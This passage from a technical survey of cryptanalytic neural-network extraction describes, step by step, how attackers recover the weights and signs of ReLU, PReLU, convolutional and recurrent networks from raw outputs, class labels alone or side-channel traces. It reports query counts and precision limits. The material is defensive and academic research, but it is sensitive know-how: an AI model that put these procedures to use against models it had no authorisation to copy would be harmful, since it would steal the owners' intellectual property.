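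The attacker takes a small step off the boundary along one coordinate, then searches along another to find the boundary again. At (10, −1) in the example, a step of 0.7 in x requires a step of 0.1 in y to return to the boundary. The effects of the two steps on the output must cancel, so the slopes in x and y are in the ratio 1 to −7. Each further coordinate requires another search, so d₀ inputs require d₀ − 1 searches.

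A search takes about 45 queries per coordinate at a precision of 10⁻¹² and 52 at 10⁻¹⁴. These figures come from dividing Chen, Dong and colleagues' query totals for trained networks by the number of inputs and starting points. They are close to the minimum, because a one-bit answer can at best halve an interval, and narrowing an interval of length 1 to 10⁻¹² takes 40 halvings.

An attacker who has information beyond the labels can get around this limit. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* combines labels with side-channel measurements (physical traces of the computation). Adversarial inputs built with the resulting copies fooled the original networks 95.8% and 96.7% of the time.

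### Guessing which neurons are active

Chen, Dong and colleagues built the first attack from normals alone, without looking for bends. If only one first-layer neuron is active at a point on the decision boundary, the output's slope there is a multiple of that neuron's weights, so the normal gives the neuron's signature. To recover a neuron in a later layer, the attacker needs a boundary point where that neuron is the only active one in its layer and every neuron in the previous layer is active. A network with n hidden neurons requires n + 1 such points, one for each hidden neuron and one for the output layer.

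The attacker can't see which neurons are active at a point, so the attack tries every way of assigning n + 1 of the collected points to the required activation patterns and computes a complete network for each. It discards networks that don't reproduce the other measured normals, then keeps the one whose labels agree most often with the oracle's.

According to the paper's appendix, extraction takes about d₀ · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε) queries, where ε is the search precision, and requires solving about n · 2^(n² + n + k) linear systems for k hidden layers. With one hidden layer, that is about 8 million systems for 4 neurons and nearly 10²³ for 8 neurons.

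The number of queries this attack needs doubles with every added neuron and is polynomial only in the number of inputs, although Carlini and colleagues and Abad and colleagues both describe the attack as using polynomially many queries. The main bottleneck is choosing the points, not the search over signs, as Carlini and colleagues claim. The signs take only one guess per layer, because all the neurons in a layer share the same unknown sign.

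The largest network the attack extracted was 25120-4-1, which has 100,489 parameters but only four hidden neurons. Extracting it was feasible because nearly all the parameters are weights on the inputs, and in the formulas above the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of inputs. The attack took 90 to 107 million queries (2^26.42 to 2^26.67), or roughly 900 to 1,060 per parameter. The 2020 raw-output attack took about 30 per parameter on a 784-128-1 network with a similar number of parameters. All the hard-label runs finished within several hours on one core.

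Searching to a precision of 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁴ raised the number of queries by 19%, from 90 million to 107 million, and cut the bound on the output error from about 0.13 to 0.0001.

The ten trained targets had just two hidden neurons each and distinguished two classes, such as the digits 0 and 1 or birds and cats, with accuracies from 69% to 95%. The attack also requires a single output, at least as many inputs as there are neurons in any layer feeding another, and a point on the decision boundary for every required pattern. The example network fails the last condition because its output is always positive when u₁ is the only active first-layer neuron, so that pattern has no boundary point.

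### Following the decision boundary to a bend

Carlini and colleagues avoid guessing activation patterns by looking for places where a neuron switches:

1. Find a point on the decision boundary between two inputs with different labels.
2. Move away in a random direction and search for a second boundary point nearby.
3. Continue in a straight line through the two points until the line leaves the decision boundary, which means that the boundary has bent.
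4. Find the boundary again just past the bend, and measure the normal on each side.

The bend is an intersection point (the paper's "dual point"), which lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's activation boundary. Around it, the two boundaries meet in an intersection space of d₀ − 2 dimensions, which consists of all directions perpendicular to both normals.

The last step takes nearly all the queries. With 3,072 inputs and 45 queries per search, finding the two normals takes about 276,000 queries, while the first three steps take a few hundred at most. With raw outputs, finding a critical point takes at least five queries and measuring the slopes on both sides takes 24,572, so an intersection point takes about 11 times as many queries as a critical point.

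The attacker also learns less from an intersection point. With raw outputs, the difference between the two slopes is a multiple of a first-layer neuron's weights. At (1.25, −2.25), where u₁ switches, the slopes are (−1, 7) and (−4, 4), which differ by −3(1, 1). With labels, the attacker learns only the directions of the slopes and might write these as (−1, 7) and (−1, 1), which gives a difference of (0, −6), not a multiple of (1, 1). The attacker knows only that the neuron's weight vector is some combination of the two normals.

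### Which bends belong to one neuron

A second intersection point of the same neuron makes it possible to determine the neuron's signature. For example, suppose a network has four inputs, and the normals are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 0, −1) at one intersection point and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 4, 1, −2) at another. The signature must be a combination of the normals in each pair. Only multiples of (1, 2, 0, −1) satisfy this for both pairs, so this vector is the signature.

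The same calculation shows whether two bends belong to the same first-layer neuron. In four or more dimensions, the four normals from two unrelated bends normally have rank 4. If the bends share a neuron, their pairs of normals have a combination in common, and the rank is 3. Carlini and colleagues describe the equivalent test on the intersection spaces. Two spaces from the same neuron both lie inside its activation boundary, so together they span at most d₀ − 1 dimensions, while spaces from different neurons normally span all d₀.

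With only two inputs, as in the example network, any two bends pass the test because any two points lie on a line. The two bends of u₁ give the correct line, x + y = −1, but the attacker cannot tell that they belong together. u₂ and u₃ have only one bend each, which does not determine the direction of the line at all. With 3,072 inputs, one bend leaves only one number undetermined.

For deeper layers, the attacker first maps both intersection spaces through the layers already recovered, using the local linear map Γ. In the test Ito and colleagues describe, the points belong to the same neuron if the two transformed spaces together have rank less than ν, the number of neurons in the previous layer that are active at either point. As with raw outputs, a bottleneck in an earlier layer can also lower the rank and produce a false match. Each point reveals only the weights from active neurons,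 so Carlini and colleagues expect to need on the order of log d points per neuron in a layer of width d.

In practice, rounding errors make the computed ranks unreliable, so the attack checks for a singular value close to zero, which indicates a missing dimension. The estimated rate of false matches is about one pair in a million. A million intersection points form about 500 billion pairs, so this rate would produce half a million false matches. In the reported tests, requiring every three points in a group to be mutually consistent removed all of them.

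Chen, Tang and colleagues later replaced this singular-value clustering with two tests that need less computation, the Normal Rank Check and the Approximate Signature Vector. They report that extraction became several orders of magnitude faster on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

### Storing the intersection spaces

A program can store an intersection space as a basis, a matrix N with d₀ rows and d₀ − 2 columns. It can instead store the intersection point and the two normals, which define the same space. The sizes below are calculated from the dimensions, for 3,072 inputs and 8 bytes per number, not measured.

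| Stored form | Numbers per point | One point | One million points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full basis | 3,072 × 3,070 | 75 MB | 75 TB |
| Point and two normals | 3 × 3,072 | 74 KB | 74 GB |

The shorter form takes about a thousandth of the memory, but the attacker has to redo some computation for every comparison. Rebuilding the basis each time would be slow, and it is also unnecessary. If p and q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two normals, then NNᵀ = I − ppᵀ − qqᵀ, and

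(ΓN)(ΓN)ᵀ = ΓΓᵀ − (Γp)(Γp)ᵀ − (Γq)(Γq)ᵀ.

The left side has the same rank as ΓN, the transformed space, but for a layer of 256 neurons it is only a 256-by-256 matrix, which takes half a megabyte. The attacker can compute it from the normals and discard it after use. However, multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares its singular values, so a value of 10⁻⁹, which 64-bit arithmetic can distinguish from zero, becomes 10⁻¹⁸ and may be lost to rounding error.

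### Signs from distances

The neuron wiggle compares how fast the output changes on the two sides of a critical point, which class labels don't show. Carlini and colleagues instead compare distances along the decision boundary. From an intersection point, they follow the boundary away from the intersection space on each side until a neuron in a later layer bends it again. On the active side, the target neuron's changes reach the later layers, so neurons in those layers should change faster and switch sooner. The side with the shorter distance therefore gets the vote as the active side.

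In the example, the test gives the right sign for u₃, while the wiggle gets it wrong at every critical point. From the bend at (12.55, −0.64), the decision boundary runs for about 4.5 units on the active side before v₁ bends it. On the inactive side, it meets only u₁, a neuron in the same layer, and then continues straight forever.

Bends caused by neurons in the same layer or an earlier one don't count. The attacker can recognize them without queries, because the weights already recovered show where those neurons switch. But following the decision boundary past such a bend requires measuring a new normal, which takes about 138,000 queries when the network has 3,072 inputs. A vote without such a bend takes a few hundred queries, and a wiggle test takes three to five queries.

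The votes are often wrong, so the attacker needs many. By Hoeffding's inequality, if a share ½ + δ of the votes agree, about ln(1/α)/(2δ²) votes are enough to limit the chance of such a majority arising by luck to α. For α = 1%, that is roughly 920 votes if 55% agree and 100 if 65% agree. The formula assumes that the votes are independent, and it does not account for a neuron that gives the wrong answer at most of its intersection points.

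Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 neurons and a fourth hidden layer of 64. They used the true weights to check how often later neurons actually changed faster on the active side.

| Layer | Faster on the active side, average neuron | Same, worst neuron | Points examined per neuron | Lowest final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
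| 1 | 100% | – | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 1,142 | 86% |
| 3 | 82% | 59% | 1,275 | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | – | 876 | 98% |

All 832 signs were correct, although 13 neurons in layers two and three had a confidence of 75% or less and needed a second run. Confidence here is 1 − α, whereas for the wiggle it is the share of agreeing votes.

The last hidden layer has no later ReLUs that could switch, so for that layer the attacker measures the distance to the boundary with a third class instead. This version of the test therefore doesn't work on a network with only two classes.

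*Normal Alignment* (2026) compares the normals at each intersection point instead of using the distances. It reports that the votes are more accurate and that most of the remaining errors are among low-confidence neurons. The method recovers every sign in polynomial time, without an exhaustive search, when combined with a hard-label version of the system of equations used for raw outputs.

### What the 832-neuron experiment left out

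The 2024 paper's claim to have extracted nearly a million parameters in polynomial time is based on the same CIFAR-10 network, which has 935,370 parameters. Finding signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and finding signs took about 8.5 hours on 256 cores. Neither time is for an attack that used only queries.

In the signature experiment, Carlini and colleagues calculated the normals from the network's weights instead of searching for them with queries. They also left out the time for clustering a million intersection points, which they expected to take weeks if done naively. For sign recovery, they supplied the intersection points and normals in advance. In both experiments they assumed all earlier layers were perfectly correct, and under that assumption they usually recovered weights to 18 bits of precision or better.

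They give no total query count, but we can estimate one from the number of queries needed to find a normal. At 276,000 queries per intersection point, a million points would take about 280 billion queries, or 2^38. An oracle answering 1,000 queries a second would need almost nine years. A few thousand points were enough for the early layers, but the later ones could require millions, because some neurons were almost always inactive and so few points revealed their outgoing weights.

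The paper leaves a full end-to-end implementation to future work. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) has since presented an end-to-end attack.

The figure of 935,370 parameters also includes 650 in the output layer, which the attack can't recover because that layer has no ReLUs and so causes no bends. *Extracting Some Layers of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Canales-Martínez and Santos, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method for recovering the output layer, as well as faster methods for contractive layers. They tested their techniques on networks trained on CIFAR-10.

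Once the attacker has the hidden layers, labels are enough to recover the output layer, as the example network shows. Its output, c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₀, is zero everywhere on the decision boundary. At the boundary point (1, −2.5), v₁ is 0 and v₂ is 3, so c₀ = −3c₂. At the boundary point (5, 7), v₁ is 12.5 and v₂ is 15.5, so c₁ = −c₂. The coefficients (c₁, c₂, c₀) are therefore (1, −1, 3) up to a common factor, and one label determines the sign of that factor.

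### Neurons that almost never switch

Ito and colleagues object that the polynomial bound does not hold for deep networks because some neurons rarely switch between active and inactive. The search for intersection points starts from random inputs, so it is unlikely to find those neurons' boundaries.

They trained five networks on handwritten digits and five on clothing images, each with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer. Average test accuracy was 94.7% on the digits and 84.8% on the clothing. They then fed the networks random Gaussian inputs and recorded how often each neuron was active. For each layer, they took the lowest probability of any neuron being active and the lowest probability of any neuron being inactive. Both shrank exponentially with depth, and in some cases a neuron stayed in the same state on every input tried. Untrained networks, tested on a billion inputs, showed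 the same decline with depth.

If a neuron is active with probability p, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Ito and colleagues collected a million intersection points and found that each neuron's share of the points was roughly proportional to this probability. A neuron that is inactive on one input in a million should therefore appear about 250,000 times less often than one that is active half the time.

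Missing a persistent neuron distorts the weights recovered for the next layer. Suppose a neuron has weights a, b and c on three neurons of the previous layer, the third of which is persistent and missing from the copy. For any small step along the neuron's activation boundary, the changes in the three inputs satisfy

aΔ₁ + bΔ₂ + cΔ₃ = 0.

The attacker sees only Δ₁ and Δ₂ and looks for weights that make their weighted sum as close to zero as possible. But with the true weights the sum is −cΔ₃, so another pair of weights will usually fit better. As the attacker collects more points, the estimate converges to the wrong weights.

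Ito and colleagues prove an upper bound on the angle between the true and estimated weights. Its main factor is proportional to c, so the error disappears if the neuron does not depend on the persistent one. A special alignment of the measurements can also remove the error, but they consider this very unlikely. To measure the error, they left one persistent neuron out of layer nine and estimated the weights of layer ten from 10 million intersection points, using 50 for each neuron. The results closely matched the bound, and the error leveled off as they added points.

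Across widths d from 16 to 256, the remaining error, measured as 1 − cos θ for an angle θ, fell as d^−1.12 for digits and d^−1.51 for clothing. If the constant of proportionality were 1, the angle at width 256 would be between 1° and 4°. That is far too large an error when the attacker has to build the next layer on this one, and the attacker can't make the target wider to reduce it. The analysis also assumes that the attacker can still match intersection points correctly, which a missing neuron may prevent.

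This is strong evidence against a polynomial bound that holds at every depth, but it doesn't prove that every deep network is hard to extract. The networks all had the same width and training procedure, and the probabilities are for Gaussian inputs. A search aimed at a particular neuron might switch it sooner than random inputs would, if any input can switch it. The network in the 2024 experiment had only four hidden layers, and the problem should be much milder at that depth.

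### Recovering persistent neurons from the next layer

Ito and colleagues use cross-layer extraction to recover a persistent neuron without seeing it switch. While the neuron stays active, its ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so its output is a linear function of the previous layer. The attacker can therefore skip the neuron and connect the next layer directly to its inputs.

In the example network, v₂ plays this part because it is active everywhere on the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker has recovered v₁ and the first layer but has found no trace of v₂. Replacing v₂ with an unknown combination of u₁, u₂ and u₃ gives

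av₁ + b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + b₃u₃ + c = 0

on the decision boundary. Four points are enough to solve for the coefficients up to a common factor.

| Point | v₁ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Result with c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−7.6, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | b₃ = −5 |
| (1, −2.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | b₂ = −4 |
| (10, −1) | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | b₁ = 3 |
| (5, 7) | 12.5 | 13 | 0 | 11.5 | a = 1 |

The coefficients (3, −4, −5) are v₂'s weights, (−3, 4, 5), multiplied by −1. The attacker can't separate v₂'s bias from the output's constant, because the two have merged into c, but doesn't need to. The expression v₁ + 3u₁ − 4u₂ − 5u₃ + 6 has the same sign as the original output on every input, so this copy always gives the right label.

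Usually the next layer is another hidden layer, and the attacker uses intersection points of one of its neurons. Matching these points is harder than before because, within one linear region, v₁ is a linear function of the first layer. Around (5, 7), for instance, any small step changes v₁ by twice the change in u₁ minus the change in u₃. The vector (1, −2, 0, 1) therefore solves every equation from that region, whichever neuron the intersection point belongs to. With only two points, such solutions usually remain, and the ordinary test reports a match every time.

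Ito and colleagues instead look for a vector that gives zero for every step within the intersection spaces but not for steps in general. In 1,000 trials, three intersection spaces were enough to tell matching sets from mismatched ones at network widths 128 and 256, and four were enough at width 64. Searching all triples of n points takes on the order of n³ comparisons. 10,000 points form about 167 billion triples, compared with 50 million pairs. Ito and colleagues recommend starting from a pair if one stands out clearly enough, or from a triple otherwise, and then adding points one at a time.

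If a layer has several persistent neurons, each neuron in the next layer reveals only one mixture of their weight vectors. With r persistent neurons, all the mixtures lie in an r-dimensional space, so their rank stops growing at r and gives the number of persistent neurons. If the attacker knows the layer's width, any neurons still unaccounted for must be dead.

Ito and colleagues tested this on a fourth layer with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons at widths 64, 128 and 256. They collected 6 mixtures at each of the two smaller widths and 15 at the largest. The rank matched the number of persistent neurons each time, and the recovered space differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸. The attacker can't recover the individual neurons but can use any basis of this space in their place, with the ReLUs removed.

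The method has trouble with neurons that are persistent only locally. If an ordinary neuron is active at every intersection point collected for a next-layer neuron, the ordinary neuron's weights can be mixed with those of the persistent neurons. The attacker therefore needs at least r next-layer neurons whose points include both active and inactive states of every ordinary neuron.

The copy is correct as long as the persistent and dead neurons stay in their usual states. If there are n persistent and m dead neurons, and each leaves its usual state with probability at most ε, the copy is correct with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. This guarantee assumes the attacker can locate intersection points without error. Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the 2024 one entirely theoretical for this reason, and leave open whether either would work despite the rounding errors that build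 up from layer to layer.

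## Numerical precision, activation functions and layer types

Rounding errors keep hard-label attacks on the deepest networks theoretical, and they also limit attacks on raw outputs. Most of these raw-output attacks assume the oracle uses 64-bit arithmetic, although many deployed networks run in 32 or 16 bits. Most also assume ReLU activations and fully connected layers. Since 2025, researchers have been dropping these assumptions one or two at a time.

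### How rounding errors enter the next layer

An attacker estimates a slope by dividing the difference between two outputs by the distance between their inputs. If each output has a rounding error of at most η and the inputs are h apart, the slope can be wrong by up to 2η/h. The attacker therefore needs h to be large enough to limit this error but small enough to avoid crossing another ReLU boundary.

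In the 2-3-2-1 example network, (2, 2) is a critical point of u₃. The output there is 11, and a step of ε along the x axis gives a second difference of −0.5ε. The table compares the size of this second difference for ε = 10⁻⁶ with the gap between neighboring numbers in each format.

| Format | Gap near 11 | Size of the second difference, in gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 280 million |
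| 32-bit | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 |
| 16-bit | 0.0078 | 0.00006 |

At 32 bits, rounding error hides the change in slope where a ReLU switches on or off. At 16 bits, the step would have to be about 0.016 for the second difference to reach even the gap between adjacent representable numbers. The example network allows steps that long, but the linear regions of large networks are often much smaller.

The attacker then uses the recovered layer to set up the equations for the next one, so its errors carry over and can grow. Suppose two first-layer neurons have weights (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and a second-layer neuron has weights 2 and −1 on them. The slope of its value is then (1, 0.9). An attacker who has recovered the second weight vector as (1, 1.101) solves

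a + b = 1 and a + 1.101b = 0.9,

which gives a = 1.99 and b = −0.99. An error of less than 0.1% in one weight has become an error of 1%, because the two weight vectors are almost parallel.

A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, a 32-bit number has 24 and a 16-bit number has 11. Carlini and colleagues saw errors grow a hundredfold from the first layer to the second when they did not use refinement, a loss of six or seven bits. At that rate, a 32-bit number would run out of significant bits in fewer than four layers and a 16-bit number in fewer than two, even if the first measurements were as accurate as the format allows.

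### Using all the outputs

Most raw-output attacks look at one output at a time, but a classifier usually returns one number per class. Abad and colleagues use all of them. In each linear region, the slopes of m outputs along d inputs form an m-by-d matrix J. If only one neuron switches between two neighboring regions, then

J₁ − J₂ = crᵀ.

For a first-layer neuron, r is its weight vector and c lists its effect on each output. The difference has rank one, so every row is a multiple of the same signature.

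Suppose the example network had a second output, 2v₁ + v₂. Crossing the boundary of u₃ at (2, 2) would change the slopes of the two outputs by (−0.5, −2) and (−1, −4), both multiples of (1, 4). If rounding turned these into (−0.52, −1.98) and (−0.99, −4.01), the ratio of the second entry to the first would be 3.81 for one output and 4.05 for the other. The rank-one matrix closest to these two measured rows gives a ratio of 4.00, with the larger row counting for more. Abad and colleagues find this matrix by singular value decomposition, which needs no further queries because each query already returns every output.

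They also propose two refinements that do take more queries. The first doubles the length of each step until a test suggests the step has left the region. The second measures slopes perpendicular to the estimated signature. If the estimate were exact, these slopes wouldn't change across the boundary, so any change shows which part of the signature is missing.

The tests used networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, and simulated each precision. The table gives results for networks trained on handwritten digits. The reported error is the median over the trials of the largest error in any weight or the bias, after scaling the weight vector to length one.

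| Method | Error, 64-bit | Error, 32-bit | Error, 16-bit | Queries, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, one output | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0041 | 0.22 | 6,268 |
| New method, one output | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0039 | 0.26 | 1,570 |
| New method, all outputs | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0008 | 0.22 | 1,570 |
| With longer steps | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.049 | 0.25 | 55,445 |
| With perpendicular slopes | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.039 | 0.30 | 201,510 |

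Using all the outputs improves accuracy but doesn't itself reduce the number of queries. The new method takes 1,570 queries whether it uses one output or all of them, with 785 to measure the slopes on each side of the boundary. At 32 bits, the extra outputs cut the error in the signature's direction by a factor of 18 on trained networks and 13 on random ones. A network with a single output, like many of those in earlier experiments, doesn't benefit.

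On trained networks, the refinements help only at 64 bits, where they reduce the error more than 30,000-fold but use 35 to 128 times as many queries. At 32 bits, they increase the error about 50-fold. The test for whether a step has left a region must distinguish a crease at the region's boundary from rounding errors. On trained networks, 44% of the steps this test accepted at 32 bits had crossed a boundary, compared with none of the 14,400 steps checked at 64 bits.

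At 16 bits, none of the methods works on trained networks. With the fixed-step method, the recovered direction is typically about 50° off. Critical points are also much harder to find, with only 1.1% of attempted crossings usable, compared with 97% at 32 bits. The query counts exclude the queries used to find these points. On networks with random weights, the refinements do help at 16 bits. Longer steps reduce the error from 0.13 to 0.064, and perpendicular slopes reduce it to 0.035.

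Rounding only the answers is a weaker defense than computing everything at low precision. Abad and colleagues cite a 2026 student project by Noman and colleagues that used longer steps to recover slopes from a network that computed at full precision but rounded its outputs. Abad and colleagues' own experiments cover only signature estimation in one hidden layer, so they don't show how far a 32-bit attack could get in a deep network.

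### PReLU networks

A ReLU sets negative values to zero, while a parametric ReLU (PReLU) multiplies them by a slope learned separately for each neuron. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave the first attack on PReLU networks. The attack assumes a known architecture, 64-bit arithmetic and slopes between 0 and 1.

Second differences still reveal the signatures of leaky ReLU neurons, but they are smaller. For a first-layer neuron with weights a and negative-side slope s, the second difference is c(1 − s)ε|a·Δ|, so a slope of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the ReLU value.

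Sign recovery is harmed more, partly because no neuron is ever inactive, so the attacker can't look for neurons whose changes fail to reach the output. The neuron wiggle also weakens, because the target neuron now affects the output on both sides of its boundary. On a 196-100-100-1 network, the wiggle got 14 signs wrong in the first layer and 28 in the second. For two larger networks, raising the number of critical points per neuron from 200 to 2,000 and then 4,000 corrected none of the errors.

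Chen, Dong and colleagues instead recover the sign and the slope s together. If a neuron's effect on the output is −1 per unit on one side of its boundary and −0.5 on the other, the first side is the positive one and s is 0.5. This works because s is below 1, but errors in the measured slopes spread to the next layer.

Their second method recovers the slopes along with the next layer's weights, instead of measuring them separately. It treats each neuron as two, one passing on positive values and the other negative values. If a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 4 on a neuron with slope 0.25, it has weights of 4 and 1 on the two halves. The ratio of these weights gives the slope, 1/4, and the larger one belongs to the positive half, which gives the sign. Refining the weights also refines the slope.

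| Network | Queries, direct method | Output error | Queries, split neurons | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-10-10-1 | 2^18.19 | 2^−12.43 | 2^15.51 | 2^−31.62 |
| 32-16-16-1 | 2^19.38 | 2^−0.85 | 2^16.40 | 2^−19.79 |
| 64-32-32-1 | 2^21.35 | 2^−5.20 | 2^18.64 | 2^−23.14 |

Splitting took six to eight times fewer queries than the direct method and gave far smaller errors. With both methods, errors can grow quickly from one layer to the next. In the 32-16-16-1 network, the direct method's largest slope error grew from 2^−18.96 in the first layer to 2^−4.90 in the second, a loss of 14 bits of precision. With splitting, the largest error started at 2^−34.31 and the loss was 10 bits. In the 64-32-32-1 network, splitting lost only 3 bits.

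Every run of the PReLU attack finished in a practical time on one core. On digit classifiers with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 40 to 60 neurons, the attack took about 77 to 103 queries per parameter, compared with 24 to 30 for the 2020 ReLU attack on networks of similar shape. With 784 inputs and two hidden layers, refinement failed for some neurons and the attack couldn't continue, so the researchers shrank the images to 196 pixels. They saw the same failure in large ReLU networks, which suggests that PReLU isn't the cause.

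The attack also works when the oracle returns probabilities instead of raw outputs, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding raw outputs. For two of the three networks tested, the attack needed only the two most likely classes and their probabilities. On one of these, a 784-10-10 digit classifier, it took 2^21.27 queries with two probabilities and 2^19.77 with all ten. On the third network, 20-10-10, the attack failed with two probabilities because it couldn't reach some of the critical points it needed.

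### Expansive PReLU networks and slopes above 1

The 2025 attack fails on expansive networks, in which a layer is wider than an earlier one. PReLU neurons are never inactive, so no weights drop out of the equations, and such a layer has more unknowns than equations.

The first layer of the example network shows the difficulty. Its two inputs feed three neurons, whose values before the activation, z₁, z₂ and z₃, always satisfy

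−5z₁ + 3z₂ + 4z₃ = −31.

Within one linear region, an attacker can therefore add a multiple of this equation to a later neuron's weights and bias without changing any output.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Slope and Structure Restrictions*, count these constraints exactly and recover signatures despite them. Their attack needs only class labels, and they tested it on several hundred expansive networks.

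They also remove the limit on slopes with a symmetry they call flip-and-scaling. If P_s is a PReLU with slope s, then for any positive s

P_s(t) = −s P_{1/s}(−t).

For example, with s = 2 and t = −3, both sides equal −6. A neuron with slope 2 is therefore equivalent to a flipped neuron with slope 0.5 and rescaled outgoing weights, so the attacker can look for whichever version is convenient.

Extraction from labels instead of raw outputs still requires many queries, because measuring the decision boundary's normal takes about 45 queries per input coordinate, as it does for ReLU networks.

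### Other activation functions

Qi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions*, cover five activations besides ReLU, with attacks in both the raw-output and hard-label settings. Each activation changes what the attacker can observe:

- **Leaky ReLU** is a PReLU whose slope is fixed in advance, so an attacker who knows the activation has no slopes to recover.
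- **HardTanh** clips values to between −1 and 1, which gives each first-layer neuron two parallel creases. The distance between them is 2 divided by the length of the weight vector, so it reveals the scale that a ReLU hides.
- **ELU** curves on the negative side, so the network is no longer exactly linear between creases.
- **The step function** returns only 0 or 1. A first layer of step neurons leaves no slopes to measure, and the attacker has to locate jumps instead. Finding each one to 12 decimal places by halving takes about 40 queries per unit of distance searched.
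- **PReLU** was already open to attack from raw outputs, and Qi and colleagues extended this to labels.

They also suggest that mixing activation functions within a network could make it harder to extract.

Carlini and colleagues (2020) considered a piecewise linear activation the one fundamental assumption of their attack. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez et al., 2026) removes this assumption for smooth functions that are almost linear outside a narrow range, such as GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid. The attack compares the nearly linear regions on either side of that range and uses higher-order derivatives instead of a sharp kink like ReLU's. For several of these activations, signatures are easier to recover than with ReLU. The attack can also identify an unknown activation function, so the attacker doesn't need to know it beforehand.

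### Convolutional and recurrent layers

An attacker can treat a convolutional layer as a fully connected one with many zeros, but this wastes memory and queries. A layer with 16 kernels of 3 by 3 pixels on a 32-by-32 color image has 432 weights, which take 3.5 kilobytes at 8 bytes each. As a full matrix, with one neuron for every kernel and position, the layer takes about 400 megabytes. Each neuron also depends on only 27 of the 3,072 inputs, so an attacker who knows which window a crease belongs to can measure 27 slopes instead of 3,072.

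Max pooling complicates this, because a neuron can switch on or off without affecting the output if a neighbor in its block has a larger value. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, use creases where the selected neuron switches on or off and creases where two neurons tie for the largest value.

A kernel with two weights, 2 and −1, shows what a tie reveals. At neighboring positions it gives 2x₁ − x₂ + b and 2x₂ − x₃ + b, and the difference is

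2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃.

The first coefficient is the kernel's first weight, and the last is its second weight with the sign reversed. The middle coefficient confirms them, since −1 − 2 = −3. The bias cancels, and the overall sign remains unknown because the attacker can't tell which neuron was larger on which side. The attack recovers the kernels from ties, which are far more common than switching points, and needs only one switching point to recover the bias and sign. Its query count and running time are polynomial, and the researchers tested it on several networks, including modern versions of LeNet-5.

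In *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) use ties in a similar way when the oracle returns probabilities. They use the pooling windows to work out where a critical point belongs and to discard false ones, which makes the attack much more efficient than treating the network as fully connected. They tested it on a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

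With labels alone, using singular values to group n intersection points in a layer of width d takes O(n²d³) operations. The June 2026 hard-label attack by Chen, Tang and colleagues reduces this to O(nd³) on average by taking inner products of approximate signatures. These products are small for unrelated neurons because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. At width 64, a typical inner product of two random unit vectors is about 0.125.

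For 10,000 points at that width, the formulas give about 2.6 × 10¹³ operations for the old method and 2.6 × 10⁹ for the new one, ignoring constants. The new method saves time but does not reduce the number of queries needed to collect the points. It relies on neurons having learned distinct features, so it may work poorly on neurons whose weights are close together, as the wiggle does.

The researchers tested the method on a fully connected network with 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs, and on LeNet-5 with max pooling. For convolutional layers, they grouped points by kernel instead of by neuron. The first layer of the original LeNet-5 has 4,704 neurons but only six kernels, so each group can include many more points.

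Average pooling is easier because it is linear and adds no creases. *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks...* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that extracted networks with average pooling from labels alone. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. The attack requires knowing the architecture and assumes that the correct solution is among the candidates it keeps.

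Recurrent networks, which process sequences, apply the same weights at every time step. Treating each step as a new layer would make a network with 1,000 steps far too deep to extract. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) choose inputs that make the network behave like a feedforward one whose depth depends only on the number of recurrent layers. The attacker must then match the order and scale of the recovered neurons across successive steps. The attack worked end to end on networks with up to three recurrent layers, using either raw outputs or labels.

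### What physical leakage adds

A device's power use and electromagnetic emissions depend on the numbers it processes. An attacker with physical access can measure them to learn things that would otherwise require many queries or prior knowledge. In 2019, Batina and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements of small processors to target a network's architecture and weights. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* reports that later work found problems with ReLUs, biases and the spread of errors.

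That paper's own attack uses measurements only to learn whether each neuron is active. Because the attacker learns this separately for every neuron, they can search for each neuron's boundary directly, without having to work out which neuron caused a crease. The measured state also determines the sign. The attack still requires knowing the architecture, but it works with 32-bit data, pooling and layers that aren't fully connected. It extracted a network with 1.7 million parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on 93.2% of predictions. For a shortened version of the image network MobileNetv1, agreement was 88.4%.

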